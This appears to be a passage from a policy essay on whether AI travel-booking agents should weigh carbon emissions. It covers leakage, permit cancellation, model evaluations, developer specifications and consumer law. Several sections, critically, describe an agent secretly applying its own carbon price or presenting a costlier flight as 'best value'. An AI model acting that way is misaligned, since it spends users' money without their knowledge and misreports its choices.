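Passengers who avoid a taxed flight may fly from another country instead. In July 2008 the Netherlands introduced a ticket tax of €11.25 on short flights and €45 on long ones, which the government abolished after a year. While the tax applied, nearly two million fewer passengers flew from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, but a million more Dutch passengers flew from foreign airports. Perino and colleagues therefore put leakage at about 50 percent. Combining this with their 21 percent waterbed effect for 2020, they estimate that a similar tax in that year would have lowered Europe's emissions by 0.4 tonnes for each tonne saved at Dutch airports (0.5 × 0.79).

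Choosing between two flights from the same airport avoids that problem, but not leakage through the oil market. When planes burn less fuel, the price of oil falls slightly and people elsewhere buy more of it. Suppose a 1 percent fall in the price raises other people's oil use by *d* percent and lowers production by *s* percent. The share of the saving that comes back is then:

*d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

If producers respond to price twice as strongly as buyers, other buyers' extra emissions offset a third of the saving, reducing it from 0.4 tonnes to 0.27. Flight B then costs $225 per tonne avoided, which is more than the EPA's estimate of the harm. If producers pump the same amount at any price, other buyers' emissions offset the whole saving, as they do under a fixed cap.

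A carbon tax confined to one country leaks through the oil market in the same way. Leakage is therefore a reason to count less than the full amount of an agent's emissions savings, whether they come from a shadow price or a legal one.

### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if some prices in an economy stay wrong, correcting another can make the outcome worse. They called this the theory of the second best.

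Perino and colleagues describe a hypothetical country that adds its own carbon charge on electricity generation to Europe's permit price. Its power stations generate less, so it imports more electricity from its neighbours. If the neighbours' power stations emit twice as much per unit of electricity, emissions there could rise by 1.33 tonnes for every tonne saved at home. Total emissions would then rise, even though the country's carbon price is closer to the harm that emissions cause.

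An AI agent that books travel could make a similar mistake. Suppose a traveller can take a flight within Europe that emits 0.15 tonnes or drive a petrol car that emits 0.10 tonnes, in a country that doesn't cap emissions from road fuel. An agent that adds the same carbon price to both will favour the car and report a saving of 0.05 tonnes. But if the cap on aviation is effectively fixed, another emitter uses the allowances for 0.15 tonnes that the flight would have needed, and the car adds 0.10 tonnes to total emissions. The top-up formula avoids this mistake because it adds nothing to the flight and, if the driver pays no carbon price, the full $190 a tonne to the car.

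Such mistakes are most likely when an agent compares options under different rules, such as a plane and a car, or a steel supplier inside a capped market and one outside it. They are also likely when it knows the emissions of only one option. Two flights on the same route are usually missing the same prices, so adding a carbon price to both is much less likely to backfire.

### Yale's carbon charge and company prices

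Yale University ran the best-known experiment with an internal carbon price. It began a pilot in 2015 that initially covered 20 buildings, according to Yale Daily News' *The University Model*, with a price of $40 a tonne, close to the federal social cost of carbon at the time. The pilot compared several designs. In one, according to Building Design+Construction, some units would get regular reports of what they would owe at the social cost of carbon, for information only. Those units faced a shadow price in the strict sense, while others faced real charges.

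*Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (Gillingham, Carattini and Esty, 2017) describes Yale's pilot. Some residential halls urged students to close their windows and adjust their radiators, and offered prizes for saving the most energy (Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax*, 2017). Some building managers found that their heating and cooling ran when nobody was there, and others installed efficient lights and motion sensors. In July 2017 Yale extended the charge to more than 250 buildings, which produce nearly 70 percent of campus emissions (Green Fiscal Policy Network, *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments*, 2017).

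The managers' discoveries suggest that a carbon price can lead people to find waste that ordinary energy bills had not revealed. But Gillingham cautioned that people on a campus are excited to try new things. A booking agent has less waste to find, because it mostly chooses between options already on sale. Yale is also in Connecticut, which belongs to the eastern states' permit system that caps emissions from power stations. By buying less electricity from the grid, Yale may have freed permits for power stations elsewhere, but no cap covered the gas it saved on heating.

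Evidence from companies is thinner. More than 500 firms considered carbon costs in their investments in 2017, according to Yale Daily News, but their prices ranged from less than a dollar a tonne to hundreds of dollars. As of 2016, only 37 firms had disclosed that an internal price had changed their decisions. More may have changed decisions without saying so, since companies seldom publish how they choose investments. An AI agent wouldn't calculate a shadow price and then ignore it, as a manager can. It would book flight B whenever B had the lower total, but it wouldn't control what happened to the permits, the empty seat or the price of oil.

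Under a proposal very close to the top-up rule, New York would have charged its power stations the difference between the social cost of carbon and the eastern states' permit price. Perino and colleagues cite a modelling study suggesting that each tonne cut in New York would have lowered emissions across the permit system by only 0.42 tonnes, even with a charge on imported electricity.

### Buying and cancelling a permit

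Instead of choosing flight B, which costs $150 per tonne avoided, a traveller who wants to reduce emissions could take flight A and pay to cancel permits. By June 22, 2026, the EU had raised €8 billion for one of its funds by auctioning 111.455 million permits, according to S&P Global, an average of about €72, or $82, per permit. At that price, permits for 0.4 tonnes cost $33, and the traveller pays $433 in total, compared with $460 for flight B. With permits from the eastern US states, at about $33 a tonne, the total is $413. Each permit covers a whole tonne or short ton, so a service would have to pool travellers' payments.

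Del Villar's *Buy and Retire Polluters' Rights to Emit CO2* recommends buying permits in systems that set their caps in advance, measure emissions accurately and allow few or no offsets, so that polluters can't buy credits when permits run short. The permits must also be scarce. Del Villar argues that a price well above zero proves this, because nobody would pay for permits they didn't plan to use. In 2007, when the EU had more permits than polluters needed, a permit cost about ten cents.

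In Europe, however, an expensive permit can still be a poor one to cancel. The Commission subtracts cancelled permits from the surplus, so at the current level, the reserve takes in one fewer permit for each one cancelled. If the EU would have cancelled the permit that the reserve no longer takes in, the traveller has spent $82 a tonne without reducing emissions. The table compares the two approaches, ignoring leakage and any effect on permit prices.

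| What the reserve does with an extra permit | Saving a tonne on a European flight | Buying and cancelling a permit at once |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it in, and the EU cancels it | Emissions fall by 1 tonne | No effect |
| Takes it in and releases it later | No effect | Emissions fall by 1 tonne |
| Leaves it in the market, because the surplus is below 833 million | No effect | Emissions fall by 1 tonne |

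In November 2017, while the EU was settling the new rules, a group called TheCompensators announced that it would temporarily stop deleting permits.

The buyer can avoid this problem by holding the permit for a few years before cancelling it. An uncancelled permit still counts toward the surplus, so the reserve takes in as many permits as before. Once the surplus is safely below 833 million, cancelling the permit removes a full tonne. The traveller has to trust whoever holds the permit not to sell it in the meantime. If cancelling at once has an even chance of having no effect, it costs $164 per tonne avoided, slightly more than flight B costs if B's whole saving is real.

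The eastern US states also adjust their supply by releasing a limited number of extra permits when prices are high. A purchase that triggers such a release removes less than a full tonne.

Governments can also undo the benefit. Herweg and Schmidt's *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-conscious Consumers* finds that buying and deleting permits increases emissions in their model. The government expects the extra demand and issues more permits to keep the price low, as Wißler (2022) explains. Real caps don't respond so neatly, but governments do loosen them to help industry. The Commission's July 2026 proposals would slow the cap's yearly decline from 4.4 percent to 3.7 percent in 2031 and 1.7 percent in 2036, according to Xinhua. Officials in Brussels might notice the extra demand if a popular AI agent offered a permit with every ticket, though they wouldn't notice a few thousand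 travellers buying permits.

Even so, an agent concerned with harm should mention buying a permit when it costs less per tonne than the cleaner flight and a reliable organisation will hold it until cancelling it would reduce emissions. At the average EU price, the extra $60 for flight B would buy permits for about 0.73 tonnes, almost twice flight B's nominal saving. The agent should only suggest this, because the traveller asked only for a flight.

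## Who may choose the number: developers, governments or users

Before an agent can add $190 a tonne to a fare, somebody has to choose $190 over $66 or $1,200 and decide that the traveller should pay. If the developer makes both decisions, a private company settles a question on which economists, philosophers and governments disagree, and its users pay. The Dutch government dropped its air ticket tax after a year, but users can't vote out a developer's carbon price and may not know they are paying it.

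Users can switch to another agent if they notice how theirs weighs carbon. But many travel companies build their agents on language models that other firms have trained, so competing agents may run on the same model and weigh carbon the same way.

Defenders of a carbon price answer that leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. An agent that compares only fares treats 0.4 tonnes of emissions as harmless, even if it has the emissions figures, and hardly anyone believes they are harmless. A developer who knows this will happen in thousands of bookings can't claim to be neutral.

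That answer is weaker than it seems, because a developer that uses zero leaves the $60 with the traveller, who asked for good value, while one that uses $190 spends it. The farmers who lose crops to the extra emissions didn't choose the developer either. That gives the developer a reason to respond to a harm it can foresee, for example by showing travellers the emissions, but it doesn't entitle the developer to spend travellers' money.

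### What models do when nobody mentions carbon

A developer who wants a model to apply a carbon cost of zero may have to train it to do so. The flight test in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* gave six models the same request 100 times each in 2024. Llama 3 and a Claude model picked the cleanest flight about half the time, though it cost more than the other flights. Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never picked it, and the other two models picked it in at most 17 percent of runs. Of 100 Americans who answered the same question, 28 percent picked it.

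Two travellers could therefore make the same request to the same Llama model, and one might by chance pay $500 a tonne or more to reduce emissions while the other would not.

Some of this apparent environmentalism may have been a habit of picking the first option, because the cleanest flight was at the top of the list. When the researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice tasks, all six models changed their answers substantially. The emissions also appeared next to each fare, and there seems to be no published test of whether current agents would look up emissions that a booking site doesn't display, or how much they would pay to reduce them.

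In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 newer models directly what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most answered between €50 and €200. Eleven gave about €100 or less, close to the price of EU permits, and most were well below the €300 at which the German Environment Agency values the damage. The booking changes from flight A to flight B at about €132, at the exchange rate used earlier for EU permits, so some of the models' answers fall below the switching price and others above it.

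The carbon price a model gives per tonne may not predict what it books. In the same study, these prices correlated only weakly with the models' other environmental answers. A model's answer about how much money it would invest to preserve ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions. The researchers warn against reading much into the differences.

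What users say about themselves can also affect a model's environmental attitudes. Kunkel and colleagues told three models things like "I am a CFO" and measured how far those attitudes moved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved most and GPT-5.2's least. That part of the study didn't cover carbon prices, but if prices shift in the same way, an agent could choose different flights for a finance director and a campaigner without either of them asking for it. A job title is poor evidence of what someone would pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, though some people would see the different treatment as respect for the user's values.

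The closest test of agents that make bookings concerns harm to animals rather than carbon. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues gave ten models tools for searching, checking availability and buying tickets. A user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Picking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 19 percent. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so the low scores partly show agents doing what the user asked.

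Brazilek and colleagues then changed only the description of the company the agent worked for, from neutral booking software to a travel firm that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches. All ten models avoided harmful bookings more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points, even though the description didn't tell the agent to avoid any particular activity.

A few sentences that travellers never see can therefore redirect a large share of bookings. If carbon works the same way, a company could write "we care about sustainable travel" into its agent's instructions and move thousands of passengers to more expensive flights without anyone choosing a price per tonne. That would be worse than a published price of $190 per tonne, because nobody could check whether the agent had paid $50 or $1,000 to avoid a tonne.

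A model left to its own judgment also might not weigh harms by their size. In the animal test, the models were more careful about activities whose welfare problems had received more publicity. An agent with the same tendency might take account of emissions from flights, which people often argue about, and ignore far larger emissions from an order of cement.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

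The philosopher Iason Gabriel explains why telling a developer to follow the user isn't enough. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he distinguishes between AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can lead to different flights for the traveller. An agent that follows revealed preferences takes flight A if the traveller has always bought the cheapest ticket. One that follows ideal preferences considers what the traveller would want after learning about the 0.4 tonnes and thinking it over, which could be flight B. An agent that serves the traveller's interests in a narrow sense saves the $60.

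Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, not to discover the true morality and build it in. He considers three ways to look for them.

The first method is to find principles that people already share, such as basic human rights. Most moral traditions accept that serious harm to strangers matters, which supports telling the traveller about the emissions. But these traditions don't agree on how much to discount a loss in 2120, so this method can't produce the $190 figure.

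Another approach is to imagine people choosing principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either the traveller in 2026 or a farmer in 2120 has good reason to want flight B, which costs the traveller $60 and spares the farmer $76 of harm. This is the best argument for a carbon price on everybody's purchases, and it includes people who can't vote. But it depends on the $76 estimate being right, which is still disputed.

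The third is to combine people's actual preferences by a voting rule. Suppose 55 of 100 users want a carbon price of zero and 45 want $400 a tonne. The agent books flight B if it uses the average, $180, but flight A if it uses the median, zero. Somebody has to choose the voting rule, and future generations still have no vote.

The philosopher Seth Lazar adds that a good purpose isn't enough to justify power over other people. It also matters how someone uses that power and whether they have the authority to use it. A developer that adds $190 a tonne could have a good purpose, and it could improve how it uses its power by publishing its reasons, applying the same rule to everyone and correcting mistakes. Authority is harder to get, because users accept a developer's terms to have a flight booked, and few would think they had also agreed to let it set climate policy.

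### What developers say about harm and steering

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish documents on how their models should behave. Both companies tell their models to consider people outside the conversation and warn against taking decisions away from users.

Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models and says that it directly shapes their behaviour (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Under the constitution, Claude should take care over helping with actions that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society, and should weigh the costs and benefits. Flight A arguably fits that description, though its 0.4 tonnes make it a very small example.

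The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own initiative than for things it is told to do. It compares this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so at the client's request. If a traveller asks a booking agent only for good value, this higher standard applies to either option. The agent spends $60 on its own initiative if it books B, and it makes an uninstructed choice that harms others if it books A without mentioning the emissions.

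Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgment in its models where it can, but it says in its constitution that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. A fixed carbon price has these advantages over letting a model weigh emissions case by case, especially since models weighed them so differently in the tests. Anthropic also worries that rules fail to anticipate some situations, and a fixed price has this problem too, for example when a cap on permits cancels the saving.

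The constitution doesn't justify lectures about flying either. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads one of the constitution's tests as a warning against being needlessly preachy, paternalistic or condescending. One line about the 0.4 tonnes would probably pass that test, but a paragraph about melting ice sheets wouldn't.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The revised version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that ignored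 emissions altogether would fit these values poorly.

But the new Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also criticises a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". An agent that applies a hidden price of $190 comes close to doing this, because the price depends on a view about how much people in 2120 should count. Under the Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and raise these where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. The agent should therefore mention the 0.4 tonnes, but it should not book flight B on the assumption that the traveller would agree.

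This fits what OpenAI has said before. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality for its users. The 2025 version of the Model Spec told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

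Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can instruct them within the company's limits, and users can instruct them within the limits those businesses set. A company travel desk could therefore openly give its agent a carbon price to apply. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec also makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override. If emissions count as a side effect, a traveller could tell the agent to ignore emissions.

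These documents are statements of intent, and people harmed by emissions can't enforce them. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as a tool for training models, not a source of legal liability, and recommends drawing more explicitly on human rights principles. Doing so might make the choice of values look less like one company's preference, but human rights principles don't specify a price per tonne.

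### Five ways to choose

The developer, the user's government or an independent panel could set the number. Users could also set it themselves in advance, or the agent could use no number and instead show users the emissions and ask them what to do.

| Arrangement | Authority for the choice | Stability | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sets a value | Weak, since users hired an agent and not a regulator | Any software update can change it | No questions, but higher fares |
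| The agent adopts the official value of the user's country | Stronger, but officials chose it for public decisions | An election can change it | No questions, but higher fares |
| An independent panel sets a value | Depends on who appoints the panel and whether it explains itself | Good, if it reviews the value on a fixed schedule | No questions, but higher fares |
| The user sets a value | Strong for the user's own money | The user can change it at any time | One difficult question |
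| The agent shows emissions and asks | Strongest, since the user approves each extra cost | No number to maintain | A question for each booking |

Using an official value means the developer doesn't have to take sides, but a government can withdraw that value. An agent that followed the US federal value throughout 2025 would have begun with the EPA's $190, lost that number after President Trump's January order, and had no value at all after the White House's guidance in May.

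The table shows which flight the agent would have booked if flight B cost $60, $10 or $2 more than flight A and saved 0.4 tonnes in each case. For the months between the January order and the May guidance, when the government had no settled number, the agent is assumed to have gone back to the first Trump administration's $7.

| Period in 2025 | Value per tonne | B costs $60 more | B costs $10 more | B costs $2 more |
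|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the January order | $190 | B | B | B |
| Between the order and the May guidance | $7 | A | A | B |
| After the May guidance | None | A | A | A |

By summer the agent would have turned down an emissions cut that cost only $5 a tonne. Its developer could say that it had followed the government without favouring either party. But the harm from a flight didn't change between January and June, and a user who had chosen the agent for its climate policy would have lost that policy without doing anything.

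State values wouldn't restore a single answer. An agent that used them would book flight B for a traveller from Minnesota, where the value is $190, and flight A for one from New York, where it is $125. The states chose these values mainly to guide utilities' decisions about power stations, which doesn't amount to telling citizens how to choose flights.

An independent panel could set the number outside the election cycle. It could publish its reasons, invite criticism, revise the number every five years and appoint one member to speak for future generations, as Hungary did with its commissioner. The panel would still have to choose a discount rate, which is an ethical decision that expertise can't settle. It would also need money and members. If AI companies supplied both, the panel would have little more authority than they do, and airlines and oil companies would have a clear target for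 lobbying. A panel's number would be most useful as a published option that users could adopt or ignore.

### What users would choose

Letting users choose respects their right to decide how to spend their own money, but few people know how much a tonne of carbon dioxide is or whether $190 is a lot to pay to avoid one. The agent could ask whether they would accept a fare up to $20 higher to avoid 0.1 tonnes, which is equivalent to $200 a tonne. Or it could ask for a yearly limit, say $100, and spend the money where it avoids the most emissions per dollar.

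Even when users can set the carbon price themselves, the developer's default still matters, because most people will probably leave it alone. If 90 percent do, the developer has chosen the price for 90 percent of users.

A developer might defend a default of $190 by claiming that most users would agree to it. Surveys give some support for a green premium, but not for the 15 percent extra that flight B costs over flight A. *LLMGreenRec* (2026) cites a PwC survey in which 54 percent of Vietnamese consumers were willing to pay up to 10 percent more for products made from recycled or sustainable materials. It also cites a survey of 19,000 consumers in eight countries in which up to 80 percent said they considered sustainability in their daily purchases, but only 1 to 7 percent had changed their buying habits.

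Actual purchases suggest that people will pay much less. A 2022 study by Sebastian Berger and colleagues examined more than 60,000 airline bookings in which customers could pay to offset their emissions. The median customer paid nothing, and the average willingness to pay was about €1 a tonne. At that rate, saving 0.4 tonnes is worth about 40 cents. If customers believed the EPA's figure and trusted the offsets, this average implies, in Hart and Zingales's model, that they gave harm to others less than 1 percent of the weight they gave their own losses.

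Many of the people offered offsets probably didn't trust them, and some may hardly have noticed the offer. A cleaner flight is more tangible, so people might pay more for it. The 28 percent of Americans who picked the cleanest flight in the model test were willing to pay at least $500 a tonne, but the money was imaginary and they were shown the emissions.

This evidence makes it hard to justify adding $190 a tonne without telling users on the grounds that they want it. It doesn't show how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, because the people paying for the flights are mostly not the ones who suffer the damage. Low willingness to pay is one reason governments use taxes and caps instead of relying on donations.

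*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* argues instead that, because people's answers vary, an assistant should follow each user's own preference. If 60 percent of people would choose the greener product, the assistant should choose it for those people, not 60 percent of the time for everybody. The researchers suggest that assistants ask about such preferences and remember the answers so they can ask less often later, but the models they tested rarely asked anything.

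Asking about every purchase would be tiresome, and impossible for an agent that restocks an office overnight. An agent could skip many unnecessary questions by asking only when avoiding a tonne costs between $66 and $283, a range that covers most of the prominent estimates. It would ask about flight B, at $150 a tonne. It would not ask about the cleanest flight in the model test, at $500 or more, and would book a cheaper one. Below $66, it could recommend the cleaner option, or book it if the traveller has allowed small extra costs. Setting the range requires a judgment about the science, but a mistake would mostly lead to an unnecessary or missed question rather than cost the user $60.

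### Using the number only in near-ties

A more modest proposal is for agents to consider emissions only when two options are almost equally good for the user. If two flights have the same fare, times and airports, booking the one with lower emissions leaves the traveller no worse off. Even an agent that counts only legal carbon prices has to break such ties, and lower emissions are a better reason to choose a flight than its position in the search results.

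If flight B instead cost $404 and flight A $400, avoiding a tonne would cost $10. That is less than any of the recent estimates of the harm, so the agent could book B without choosing between DICE and GIVE. The rule also limits how much of users' money the developer can spend. With a ceiling of $5 a booking, users would pay at most $5 million extra over a million bookings, compared with $60 million if the agent booked the original flight B every time.

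The $5 ceiling on extra cost needs a second condition. If flight B costs $4 more and saves only 0.01 tonnes, the traveller pays $400 a tonne, which is poor value even for a small sum. An agent could add a requirement that each tonne avoided costs less than, say, $30. It also has to check that the flights are otherwise equivalent, since leaving at five in the morning isn't the same as leaving at ten, even if the fares match.

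Airlines would adapt to the rule. One with newer planes could raise its fare by $4 and still get the booking, so the user's extra money would reward a clean fleet without necessarily cutting emissions. Near-ties between fares may also be too rare for the rule to save much carbon. The rule suits a developer that wants a defensible default, but not one that believes emitters should pay for all the harm they cause.

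Users still deserve to know about the $4. Few of them would mind, which makes it easy to tell them.

### Open use and hidden steering

Suppose two agents both apply a carbon price of $190 a tonne, and flight B costs $60 more than flight A but emits 0.4 tonnes less. One agent shows both flights with these differences and lets the user turn the carbon price off. The other returns flight B as the best value. The second agent has misled the traveller even if the carbon price is exactly right, because most people take "best value" to mean value to themselves. Disclosing the carbon price in the terms of service would barely help, since hardly anyone reads them before booking a flight.

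Consumer law also supports telling users about the carbon price. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which can include leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. Sixty dollars on a $400 fare would matter to most customers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading omissions, and it requires services that search different sellers' products to disclose the main parameters behind their rankings. A carbon price that moves flight B above flight A looks like such a parameter. The ranking rule applies less clearly to an agent that buys one ticket without showing a ranking.

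An agent that promotes its carbon price can mislead people too. On a route within Europe, flight B may emit 0.4 tonnes less than flight A, but booking B may not lower total emissions by that much, because another company may use the spare permits. The agent should state only the difference between the flights unless it has checked the effect on total emissions.

No federal law stops a private company in the United States from putting a carbon price in its agent. In July 2025, however, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still treat climate damage as a risk of their products, but they would have less official support for doing so.

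An executive order from the same month requires language models sold to the federal government to be ideologically neutral. It tells developers not to build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers on purpose, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A hidden price of $190 would be risky under this order, because Trump has called the social cost of carbon politicised. A price that the user can see and switch off is much more likely to fall within the exception. The order doesn't explain why a price of zero would be neutral.

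In Europe, by contrast, Kunkel and colleagues, two of whom work for the German Environment Agency, want EU digital law to cover AI's environmental risks, for instance by treating them as systemic risks. A developer that sells the same agent in both markets could face complaints in Washington if the agent counts carbon and in Berlin if it doesn't.

The press has also begun to ask who chooses the models' values. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in October 2026 by the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, profiled the ethicists behind Anthropic's constitution. A secret carbon price would be a much bigger story than a philosopher's views on morality, and it would give users a good reason to distrust the agent's other recommendations. A developer that shows the fare, the emissions and the carbon price per tonne will still get complaints about the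 carbon price, but users can check it, change it or book flight A.
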